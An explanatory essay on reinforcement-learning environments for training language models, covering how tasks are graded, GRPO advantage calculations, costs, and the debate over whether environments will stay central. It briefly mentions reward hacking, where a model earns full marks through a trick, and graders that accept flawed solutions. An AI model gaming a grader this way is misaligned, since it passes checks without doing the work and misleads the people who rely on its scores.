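# Whether reinforcement-learning environments are a lasting way to improve AI or a temporary step

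## What a reinforcement-learning environment is and what is in dispute

In the training of large language models, a reinforcement-learning environment is a setting in which a model attempts tasks. It contains files, tools or simulated software that change as the model acts on them. A program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make successful actions more likely. AI developers have trained models this way on a large scale since about 2024, first on mathematics and programming problems and now on copies of office software. An industry of specialised companies has formed to build the environments.

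Researchers disagree about how long reinforcement-learning environments will remain an important way to improve AI. Some expect building more and more of them to be the main source of progress for years to come. Others consider them an expensive stopgap, useful until models can learn from real work or by some more efficient method. The debate often treats several separate claims as one, though each could be true or false independently, and distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how the training works.

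### Where environments enter the training of a model

Developers train current models in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, attributes a model's command of language, its factual knowledge and the beginnings of its reasoning to this stage. The resulting model is called the base model.

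Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on selected or generated material. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe it as a bridge to the later stages that strengthens chosen abilities such as mathematics and coding. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for an intermediate phase that is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate chosen examples, either answers to instructions or whole sequences of actions. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. In this stage the model learns from its own attempts, while the tasks and the scores come from outside.

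*MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) describes the full training sequence for a recent pair of models. The team pretrained the larger model on 30 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on a mixture that included records of agents at work (an agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps). A short round of supervised fine-tuning followed, and only then did the team put the model into environments for reinforcement learning.

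Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories. They found that laboratories use environments not only for reinforcement learning but also to test models and to produce good examples for models to imitate. Reinforcement learning is the main use, and an employee of one startup put demand for it at 10 to 20 times the demand for tests. Developers also add successful attempts to the data for mid-training, so some of what a model learns in an environment can reach its successor as ordinary training text.

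### One task, from instruction to weight update

Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions open to the model and everything that determines their effects, such as a file system or the state of a simulated application. They define a task as one objective within that environment, made of an instruction and a grader (the program or judging model that scores an attempt). Other writers define the environment differently. Hanchung Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, includes the tasks and the grader, which he calls a verifier. Counts of environments are therefore hard to compare. One imitation of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

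When the task is to fix a bug in a code repository, the environment is a container, an isolated space on a computer, that holds the repository as it was before the fix, along with tools for reading files and running commands. The instruction describes the bug. Xiaomi's team uses the public issue report if it is complete enough. Otherwise, a language model writes a description from the known fix and is instructed to leave out details that would give away the solution.

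The model first writes some reasoning and then a command in a special format, for instance to open a file. Generation pauses while the environment executes the command and adds the output to the text, and then the model continues. This may repeat for many turns as the model reads the failing test, edits a file and runs the tests again. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Training requires several rollouts of the same task, and Wolfe's *Agentic RL* explains that each needs a fresh copy of the environment because edits made in one attempt would otherwise affect the others.

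When the model stops, the grader runs two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the broken code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The "pass-to-pass" tests check that everything else still works. The rollout scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. For tasks that come with a known fix, Xiaomi's team keeps only those whose tests behave correctly with and without the fix in eight repeated runs. Even with a stable grader, a model can get full marks by using a trick, which researchers call reward hacking.

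The scores now have to become a change in the weights. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model, often of similar size, to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO does without the second model and compares each rollout with the others in its group, meaning the other attempts at the same task:

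advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the basic version, every token the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It also limits how much each probability can change. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calculates that under the usual setting a token with a probability of 1% can rise to at most 1.2% in one update. A pointless detour in a successful rollout gets the same reinforcement as the edit that fixed the bug, and only comparison across many rollouts separates the two.

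### Why a task must be neither too hard nor too easy

Suppose the model tries to fix the bug 64 times, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, and 4 attempts succeed. The group mean is 4/64, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.0625 × 0.9375, or about 0.242. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about +3.9, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about −0.26. The total advantage of the 4 successes is exactly as large as that of the 60 failures, with the opposite sign.

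With 32 successes out of 64, the advantages would be +1 and −1. A rare success thus counts for more than a common one, and dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the effect, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Measured by the sum of absolute advantages, the division raises the weight of the group with 4 successes from about a quarter to about half that of the evenly split group.

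If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The laboratory has then paid for 64 rollouts that leave the model's weights unchanged.

How often this happens depends on the success rate. If the model solves a task with probability p, a group of 64 contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^64. This is about 73% when p is 2%. When p is 0.1%, it is about 6%, so roughly fifteen groups in sixteen are wasted, and reaching 73% again would take groups of nearly 1,300 rollouts. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees used a similar threshold in practice, wanting a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

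Developers now filter out the useless groups. *DAPO* describes a procedure that keeps sampling until a batch contains only tasks with mixed results. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50 points when this procedure was added as the last of several changes. Xiaomi's team apply a similar filter to batches of 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that filtering with a fixed group size biases training towards problems of medium difficulty and discards the hard ones, from which the model might learn most. It proposes running more rollouts on the hard tasks.

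These figures assume all-or-nothing scores. A grader that awards partial credit can distinguish between failed attempts, and *MiMo-V2.6* describes a grader that also ranks the successful attempts within a group. Not every developer still uses GRPO. Wolfe cites GLM-5.2, whose developers returned to a form of PPO because very long rollouts break into varying numbers of pieces, which makes them harder to compare within a group. But whatever the algorithm, if the model never succeeds and the grader gives no partial credit, the update has no better behaviour to favour.

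A task is therefore useful only while the model solves it sometimes but not always. *DAPO* reports that the share of fully solved tasks kept growing during training, and one of Barber and Denain's sources would discard a task at a success rate of around 70%. As a model improves, it needs harder tasks, which people or programs have to make.

### From competition problems to office work

The current wave began in September 2024 with o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that its performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Barber and Denain describe its training material as mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, which need little or no simulated world, and DeepSeek-R1 soon made a similar approach public. By 2026 interest had shifted towards workplace tasks.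 One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematics "might be shrinking", while others expected rapid growth in tasks such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, and in longer tasks that cross several applications. Xiaomi's team now build local imitations of workplace software, fill them with consistent documents and databases, and grade the results against lists of yes-or-no criteria. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) also generates simulated workplaces and uses them for supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Rollouts have become longer too. *DeepSeekMath* cut answers off at 1,024 tokens and *DAPO* at 20,480, while rollouts in *MiMo-V2.6* average between 110,000 and 150,000.

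### What "durable" can mean

The most modest claim is that learning from scored attempts will stay in use. This would hold even if models practised on real work instead of in simulated offices, as long as something still scored their attempts. It would also hold if the method shrank to a minor step, like supervised fine-tuning in *MiMo-V2.6*, which is still used as a short preliminary stage.

A stronger claim, about returns, is that additional environments will keep producing similar gains per dollar. This depends on the price of tasks and computation as well as on what models learn. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) favours building more environments, but lists the diminishing benefit of merely adding more varied ones as a key challenge. Falling returns would mean that a laboratory doubling its stock of environments should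 expect a smaller gain than it got from the previous doubling, but they would not make the method obsolete.

Another claim, necessity, is that developers will keep needing purpose-built environments. Huang and colleagues call environments "indispensable producers of experiential data", but they define an environment as everything outside the agent, including the activities of users. A model learning from its customers is therefore also learning in an environment, which makes their statement close to true by definition. It doesn't settle whether anyone will still need to build environments such as an imitation spreadsheet program in five years.

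The boldest version of the claim is that training in environments will remain the largest source of improvement. This could be false even if environments are necessary and their returns stay steady, because pretraining or some new technique might improve faster. Testing it requires dividing a model's progress among its causes, which is difficult when the training stages build on one another. Evidence that a model improved during reinforcement learning directly supports the modest claim but gives much weaker support to the boldest one.

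### What "temporary" can mean

People who call environments temporary may mean that another method will replace them. For example, a model might learn the same skills from its daily work through continual learning, which means gaining and keeping new abilities after the main training ends. Developers would then have less reason, or none, to build environments.

Environments can also be temporary in the sense that their results become training data for later models. A model finds a good way to do a task through many scored attempts, and the developer saves the rollouts. A later model then learns the skill by training on them as text, without repeating the search.

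There is direct evidence that absorption can work, at least in small models. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps with MaxRL, a relative of GRPO that weights hard tasks differently, and saved every rollout. They then trained the base model again, this time by plain imitation of the saved rollouts in their original order, with one update per batch. This second model received no scores and saw the wrong answers along with the right ones. Throughout training, it stayed, on average, within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the first model on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and logic.

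The order of the batches mattered a great deal. When the team replayed them backwards, accuracy on one mathematics benchmark rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the model reached the early, weaker rollouts. Accuracy depended on the quality of the rollouts the model was imitating at the time. Training repeatedly on the last batch alone, 0.1% of the total, was often enough to nearly match the fully trained model. On a set of logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the base model trailed the fully trained one by 71.9 points, and imitating that single batch cut the gap to 0.9 points. An even smaller model, with 360 million parameters, needed the last 50 batches to come equally close on school mathematics.

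Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into discovering better behaviour, and that learning the behaviour once it is found takes comparatively little. They used models that are tiny by current standards and short problems with checkable answers, so the result may not hold for tasks as long as a day's work in simulated software. *ROSS* (2026) offers some support from longer tasks. It reuses successful rollouts from an earlier run of repository repairs as supervised training text and reports a gain on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. In further tests, saved rollouts also improved the checkpoint from before the original run, so they were useful beyond the model that had produced them.

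Replacement would end the demand for environments. Absorption uses up particular tasks, because a model trained on their solutions may solve them every time and learn nothing more from them. But someone still had to produce the rollouts containing those solutions, and the next model will need tasks that it cannot yet reliably solve.

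## The case that environments are a lasting engine of progress

Until 2020, the usual way to get the best results from a language model was to pretrain it on general text and then fine-tune it for one task. OpenAI's GPT-3 often beat such specialised models when given a few examples in its prompt, mainly because of its scale. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning is now where language modelling was before GPT-3. Laboratories train models on narrow, specialised environments, and the resulting skills break down soon after conditions change. The paper predicts that models trained across thousands of varied environments would adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

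Dwarkesh Patel describes the laboratories' strategy similarly in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He says they expect millions of checkable tasks to teach a model general problem-solving, including how to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity, though he doubts that this will be enough.

The GPT-3 comparison is an analogy, and Barnett and colleagues report no experiment in which transfer grew with the number of environments. The cases also differ because GPT-3 learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, whereas somebody has to build an environment before a model can train in it.

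Environments could stay important even if the leap in generality never came. A lab could pick a valuable skill that its models lack, build tasks that exercise it, add them to the next training run and then move on to another skill. Each round might improve little beyond the skill it targets, but enough rounds would cover a great deal of office work. This route would be slower than the GPT-3 route and would need more environments, each of which would improve the model less.

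The three authors have a commercial interest in the answer. They run Mechanize, a company that builds environments, and their essay ends with a job advertisement for engineers to build them. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced the company in April 2025, promising simulated workplaces that would make it possible to automate the whole economy. They put the potential market at roughly $60 trillion a year, the total earned by the world's workers. Their investors include Patel, so opinions in this dispute do not always match financial interests.

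### Ten thousand years of practice

Barnett and colleagues estimate how much practice a GPT-3 moment would take, measured by how long people would need for the same tasks. They start from DeepSeek-R1, which they say trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours to do them, or just under six years without a break. They put the computation for this training at 6 × 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Matching the pretraining budget of a leading model would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times as much. With the same number of attempts per task and passes through the data, the practice would also have to grow a thousandfold, to about 6,000 years.

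Given the uncertainty, the authors put the figure on the order of 10,000 years and compare it with the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V. The comparison is a little generous if the software figures count ordinary working years, as seems likely. At 2,000 hours per working year, 6,000 years without a break would be about 26,000 working years, or two to three such projects.

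DeepSeek's figures differ from both starting numbers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the 600,000 items are worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning, collected from a partly trained version of the model. For reinforcement learning, the paper lists about 80,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, along with 66,000 general prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Elsewhere it describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, as 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, or 1.6 passes through the data. That would imply about 208,000 problems, so the paper's counts do not match each other. At five minutes per problem, 80,000 problems would take about nine months of nonstop work, and 208,000 would take about two years.

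The computation was smaller too. The figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP matches an estimate that Epoch AI (2025) published soon after the model's release. DeepSeek had not yet stated how many rollouts each update used, so Epoch AI assumed the same numbers as in DeepSeek's earlier work: 1,024 problems with 64 attempts at each. It called this assumption the biggest source of uncertainty in its estimate. The paper now reports 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 512 rollouts per step instead of 65,536.

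DeepSeek also reports using about 142,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero and R1. In a separate analysis of research and training budgets, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed. If so, the training took between 2.5 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, at most about a sixth of the essay's figure.

The two errors largely cancel because the result depends on the computation spent per problem. Barnett and colleagues' numbers imply 10^18 FLOP per problem, and the corrected numbers imply roughly 10^17 to 10^18. The corrected calculation gives about 5,000 to 50,000 years, which still includes the original round figure.

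The estimate is still extrapolated from one training run on short problems. A larger model uses more computation per token, and a task in simulated office software may take more tokens per minute of human work than a mathematics problem. Either would reduce the years of practice possible with the same amount of computation.

DeepSeek's cost figures do support another of the essay's claims, that reinforcement learning could grow a great deal without raising the total cost much. At $2 per chip-hour, the reinforcement learning cost about $284,000. Epoch AI put the cost of pretraining the underlying model at $5.3 million. DeepSeek could have spent about 19 times as much on reinforcement learning before it cost as much as pretraining.

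### Replication training

Nobody could write thousands of years' worth of tasks by hand, any more than GPT-3's developers could have written its training text themselves. Barnett and colleagues suggest building tasks from existing software, a method they call replication training. The developer picks a program, such as a command-line tool that implements an obscure encryption algorithm, and gives the model a detailed specification of it. The model has to write its own version, and the grader checks whether that version behaves identically to the original.

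Tasks would be plentiful because the internet is full of software, and they could grow from small tools to websites, professional applications and games. The authors think such work would exercise abilities that current models lack, such as following long instructions exactly, noticing earlier mistakes and maintaining quality over a project that would take a person about a month.

They also note that tests thorough enough to establish that two programs behave alike still take substantial engineering effort, and that exact copying is rare in ordinary programming, outside jobs such as rewriting an old system. In the company's launch announcement, the founders said they wanted to simulate work that lacks clear criteria for success and involves coordinating with other people. A further limit of replication training is that it avoids such work by choosing tasks in which success has an exact definition.

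Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training will be the last step before the full automation of labour. A model that could reproduce complex software might still be poor at management, or at planning outside programming. They suggest it could be a "bridge to the next paradigm", as pretraining was for reinforcement learning. So even these advocates expect the kind of environment they consider most promising to be replaced, though they do not say whether its successor would also need purpose-built environments.

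### Experience as the next source of data

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, give a more general reason to expect environments to last. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that models that imitate people can become competent at many things but will probably not surpass people in the areas that matter most. They also argue that developers have used up or will soon use up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and that any fixed method of generating artificial data will fall behind as the model improves. Data from the model's own interactions can keep up, because a better model gets into new situations and produces new data.

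The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks formal proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Formal mathematics suits this method unusually well because the checker can judge any proof without a person having to design a new grader, whereas a simulated office has no equivalent checker.

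Silver and Sutton, however, expect agents to learn in the real world rather than in simulated offices, over months or years, from rewards that measure the consequences of their actions. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. They see training in simulators as mostly a past approach. It produced systems that mastered Go and StarCraft but did not extend from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

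They also warn that if human judges rate a model's actions without seeing the consequences, the model cannot discover strategies better than those the judges can recognise. An expert's checklist for a simulated expense report seems to have the same weakness. Their essay therefore supports the modest claim that models will go on learning from scored attempts. It gives little support to the claim that laboratories will go on needing copies of office software, although they allow simulators some role, such as measuring the strength of a new material.

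Barber and Denain cite the researcher Kevin Lu's view that scaling up environments is one of the key challenges for continued progress. They similarly conclude that a laboratory that increases its RL compute without varied, high-quality tasks risks wasting much of it.

Their interviewees described a shortage of good management more than of expertise. One founder said that finding specialists to write tasks "isn't that hard", but that supervising them and checking their work is hard. Another interviewee worried about contractors who secretly let a language model do the job. One startup could have earned more if it had been able to produce more tasks of the required quality. A lab researcher complained that many environments are useless because people generate imitation websites with AI tools and leave them full of bugs.

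A shortage like this explains why another good environment is worth a lot today. It is weaker evidence that environments will stay valuable, because their price would fall if AI systems learned to build and check them reliably.

### Prices and budgets

Most of the per-task prices that Barber and Denain heard around the turn of 2026 were between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software-engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. The simulated applications cost extra. Imitation websites sell for about $20,000, according to an industry report that Barber and Denain cite, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. If 300 tasks shared a copy at that price, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each.

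One founder described contracts worth seven figures or more per quarter, while a researcher at a smaller laboratory had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. Exclusive access to an environment costs four to five times the ordinary price. Laboratories presumably pay this premium because they think particular tasks could put them ahead of a competitor.

In the largest reported budget for environments, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, according to a September 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site. A discussion is weaker evidence than a purchase, but the sum is large. For comparison, Scale AI, then a leading supplier of training data of all kinds, had revenue of just over $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm. Computation costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19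 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026, roughly double the figure for 2025.

Suppliers' sales don't reliably show how much AI laboratories value environments. Several laboratories mostly stopped buying from Scale after Meta's deal with the company because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were requesting, though they still needed data. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees saw "substantially more in-housing" as laboratories set up their own data teams, which keeps training priorities secret and saves the supplier's margin. A startup could therefore lose sales while total spending on environments rose.

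Software companies are also getting involved. OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe on shopping, and Anthropic has worked with Benchling on biology. Barber and Denain think such partners probably often help create environments or tasks. Other companies are resisting AI agents. Amazon has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site, which gives laboratories a practical reason to train on imitation sites even if they would prefer real ones.

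In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that AI companies might sensibly spend 5% of their budgets on environments. For a company with a budget in the tens of billions of dollars, that could easily come to $1 billion, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each.

If each of those million environments held one task that takes a person eight hours, together they would provide about 900 years of uninterrupted practice. Mechanize's 6,000 years would take about 6.6 million such tasks and cost $6.6 billion, and 10,000 years would cost about $11 billion. The largest laboratories spend sums like these on computation, but the sums are several times the largest reported budget for environments. Training at this scale therefore depends on making good tasks cheaply, which replication training is meant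 to do.

### How much computation a task is worth

Mechanize has also argued that labs should pay more for each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that compute and tasks are complements, so a lab that spends heavily on one and skimps on the other wastes most of its money. If training on a task costs $2,400 in compute, it makes little sense to save money by buying a poor task for $100.

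The $2,400 estimate is based on an assumed length of 500,000 tokens per rollout. Rollouts on the most advanced tasks had already reached about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and their length was growing about fivefold a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4's output, one rollout costs $7.50. With 64 attempts, a task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over the assumed five runs.

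Greenblatt estimates that the computation for a hard software-engineering task costs only $10 to $1,000. He assumes 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. His range appears to cover a single run, since he mentions reuse in later runs separately. The table shows how the different assumptions change the result. Its last row combines the Grok 4 price and Mechanize's five runs with the figures reported for MiMo-V2.6, which are rollouts of about 130,000 tokens and groups of 16.

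| Assumptions | Cost of one rollout | Number of rollouts | Computation per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, five runs | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| Erdil and colleagues, one run | $7.50 | 64 | $480 |
| Five runs with the 16 attempts stated in *DeepSeek-R1* | $7.50 | 80 | $600 |
| Redwood Research, low end | $0.10 | 100 | $10 |
| Redwood Research, high end | $1 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Five runs with the rollouts of MiMo-V2.6 | $1.95 | 80 | $156 |

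For a single run, Mechanize's $480 falls within Greenblatt's range. His estimates are mostly lower, even though he allows for more rollouts than Mechanize does. His lower cost per rollout can explain the difference, since Mechanize's $7.50 is between 7.5 and 75 times what he assumes.

Much of that difference comes from the price per token. Epoch AI recorded a price of $2.20 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and at that rate even a rollout of 500,000 tokens would cost $1.10. Erdil and colleagues chose a customer price, reasoning that a laboratory could sell the same computing time instead of training with it. This is reasonable if customers would buy the time, but otherwise the relevant figure is the cost of running the chips, without the seller's profit.

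Rollout length also matters. Erdil and colleagues expected half a million tokens per rollout by about August 2026, but Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 averages less than a third of that. Other developers may train on much longer tasks.

These differences affect how much a laboratory should pay for a task. If training on a task uses $2,400 of computation, paying $2,000 for the task is sensible. If it uses $156, the same task would cost more than ten times as much as the training it supports, and by Mechanize's reasoning the laboratory should look for cheaper ones. Erdil and colleagues predicted that laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, by August 2026. About halfway through that year, Barber and Denain found prices of $200 to $2,000, which could have been still rising toward the predicted level or already settled.

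### Steady progress without a jump

Some proponents of environments expect them to speed up AI progress sharply. They argue that labs have scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments because good ones were hard to obtain quickly, and that capabilities will jump once good ones arrive. Greenblatt, who wrote his essay to dispute this view, believes that better environments already drove a substantial part of progress in late 2024 and 2025. He therefore sees further improvements as part of the existing trend and thinks progress would slow without them.

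His reasoning applies to AI research in general. A smooth trend is the sum of many advances, including several that seem large enough to break it to the people working on them. Companies keep moving effort towards whatever seems most promising. If they have only recently turned to the quality of environments, they took the people and money from other work that was probably almost as useful, so the net gain is smaller than it looks.

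He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that companies will leap ahead once they stop bungling their largest training runs. Even a fourfold gain in effective computation would equal only about half a year of progress, and companies will probably always bungle their largest runs to some extent because they keep moving to bigger ones. He allows for surprises, and counts perhaps two breakthroughs in the past twenty years that clearly broke the trend.

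Greenblatt takes a moderate position on durability. He expects the quality of environments to matter a great deal over the next year or two and perhaps longer, though probably not to be the most important factor. He also suspects that better methods of creating training data will carry over less well to models several years from now than other kinds of algorithmic progress will. If so, part of what laboratories now spend on environments buys an advantage that will fade.

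In 2025, he said that a simple extrapolation would have models completing half of all self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a person a month in three years' time. The research organisation METR measures this as a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. To grow from that to a working month of about 167 hours in three years, the horizon would have to double every six to seven months.

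Models' time horizons grew much faster than in the extrapolation that Greenblatt quoted. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, which implies a doubling about every three months since GPT-5. The exact pace is uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's January update estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with more than six months over the whole series since 2019. Progress after GPT-5 was faster than the longer trend but roughly matched the recent one, which fits Greenblatt's view that no new jump was coming. However, the recent trend covers the same years in which laboratories began to train on environments at scale, and Greenblatt himself thinks that reinforcement learning and reasoning models probably pushed progress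 in 2025 somewhat above the earlier trend. Environments may therefore be part of why progress sped up. The time horizon cannot settle this, because it measures what a finished model can do and does not separate the effect of environments from the effects of pretraining and of the extra computation spent on each answer.

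## The case that environments are a temporary step

Some people expect human-level AI within a few years and also expect a great deal from training in environments. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that these expectations conflict. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Either models will soon learn new skills on the job, as people do, or they will not.
2. If they will, rehearsing each skill with them beforehand is pointless.
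3. If they will not, human-level AI is not near.
4. Either way, building ever more environments makes no sense as a route to human-level AI within a few years.

He uses "human-level AI" to mean roughly a system that could automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He points out that people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He sees the same problem in robotics. A person needs very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. No AI system learns that quickly, so companies have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

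Patel's argument is aimed at people who expect human-level AI soon, and it does not establish that environments will soon be obsolete. If models stay poor at learning on the job, laboratories will have to train each valuable skill in advance, which gives them a strong reason to keep building environments. Patel expects human-level AI within a decade or two, and environments could be useful for much of that time.

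The first step also leaves out a gradual transition, which he considers likely. He expected laboratories to release something they call continual learning in 2026, but thought reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. In the meantime, a model might learn some things from its users and still need practice at others. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* predicts a weaker substitute, in which companies update their models so often that the improvement feels like continual learning, even though no model learns from its own failures in use.

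### Skills worth training once

One reply to Patel is that even if a model could learn a skill on the job, teaching it once during training may be much cheaper than teaching it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company or setting.

Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed what makes human workers valuable. The laboratory would need one training pipeline for its own way of preparing slides, another for its next small task, and so on. A person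 can learn each task from a few words of explanation or from practice, and will have a hundred such tasks in a day.

The cost per person of teaching a model a skill depends on how many people use it. Suppose a skill takes 300 tasks at $1,000 each, a price within the range Barber and Denain reported. If a million people use the skill, the $300,000 comes to 30 cents per person. If the skill is reading one laboratory's slides, a single customer has to pay the full amount for a small part of one biologist's job. The reply therefore works only for widely shared skills, and Patel does not estimate how much office work relies on them.

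The price could also fall. If a model could build the slide-reading environment for $300, the laboratory might well pay. Patel suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026 that a model might write its own environments based on one user's work and practise in them, though he considers this speculative. Models would then still train in purpose-built environments, but the companies that now sell them might go out of business.

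He does not discuss another reason to rehearse, which is that mistakes in real work can do harm. Airline pilots can learn on the job, but they still train in simulators because errors in the air are so dangerous. A model that learned bookkeeping by working for customers would make its beginner's mistakes in their accounts.

### Leaving the rest to an automated researcher

Another reply is that environments only have to produce an automated AI researcher, not teach every job, because millions of copies of that researcher could then work out how to learn efficiently from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve this problem, however many copies there are, when people have struggled with it for most of a century.

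He adds that the labs do not behave as if they believed it. Automating AI research does not require a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, yet labs train models in such skills. This is weak evidence, because a company that expected to automate research in three years would still need revenue until then, and customers pay for office work.

His first point is stronger, but it assumes that inventing a learning method requires the ability the method would supply. A mediocre chess player can write a program that beats grandmasters, so this isn't true of every invention, but it may be true of a learning method if research depends on learning from surprising results.

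Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* defends the automated researcher on different grounds. It argues that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less computation and data, so a shortage of data would slow runaway improvement but not prevent it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts this because past efficiency gains seem to have come largely from better data. He also asks how researchers confined to a data centre could tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

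Reed argues that a large stock of environments is not such a set, because tests are incomplete stand-ins for real work. He cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. If so, automated researchers could spend a long time improving scores without improving what the scores are supposed to measure. Reed warns that some of his claims are flippant, and he calls part of his case about missing data a guess.

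### Whether practice can teach a model to learn

The most hopeful reply is that training across enough environments would teach a model how to learn. Practice with a spreadsheet would then matter mainly for teaching the model to handle unfamiliar tools. Barnett and colleagues predict this shift, which they call a GPT-3 moment.

Patel did not answer this reply in December 2025. He came closest when he said that laboratories' spending on particular skills suggests they expect models to keep generalising poorly. But a laboratory that hoped to build a general learner would also buy thousands of varied environments, so the spending fits both explanations.

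Patel put the question to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in a February 2026 interview. According to Reed, Patel pressed him repeatedly, and each time Amodei compared reinforcement learning with the way pretraining began to generalise at the time of GPT-2. Reed finds the comparison weak. He writes that after well over a year of heavy investment in reinforcement learning, he would have expected AI companies to demonstrate broad generalisation if they had it.

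By June, Patel was giving the optimists' case at length on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Models need about a million times as much data as people do during training, but a developer can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. On this view, the ability that matters is learning within a session, and models have been getting better at it. An employee may take six months to become productive. If six months of work could fit into the context window (the text a model can take into account at once), the model might do the job without any change to its weights. That would weaken the third step of his dilemma, because human-level AI could then arrive without continual learning in the strict sense.

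Patel now calls it an open empirical question whether training generalises that far. He has doubts partly because Amodei remarked that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since it was about the length of the text a model works with rather than its ability to learn a new trade.

His practical objections are better. In Llama 3 70B, the temporary memory that the model builds up as it reads grows by 320 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes. Newer designs can store this more compactly, but what one copy learns still doesn't reach the others unless it gets back into the weights. Patel had also complained that a model learns his taste in prose over several paragraphs and loses it when the session ends. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi thinks the user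 is partly responsible for this and that putting more work into the tools would help.

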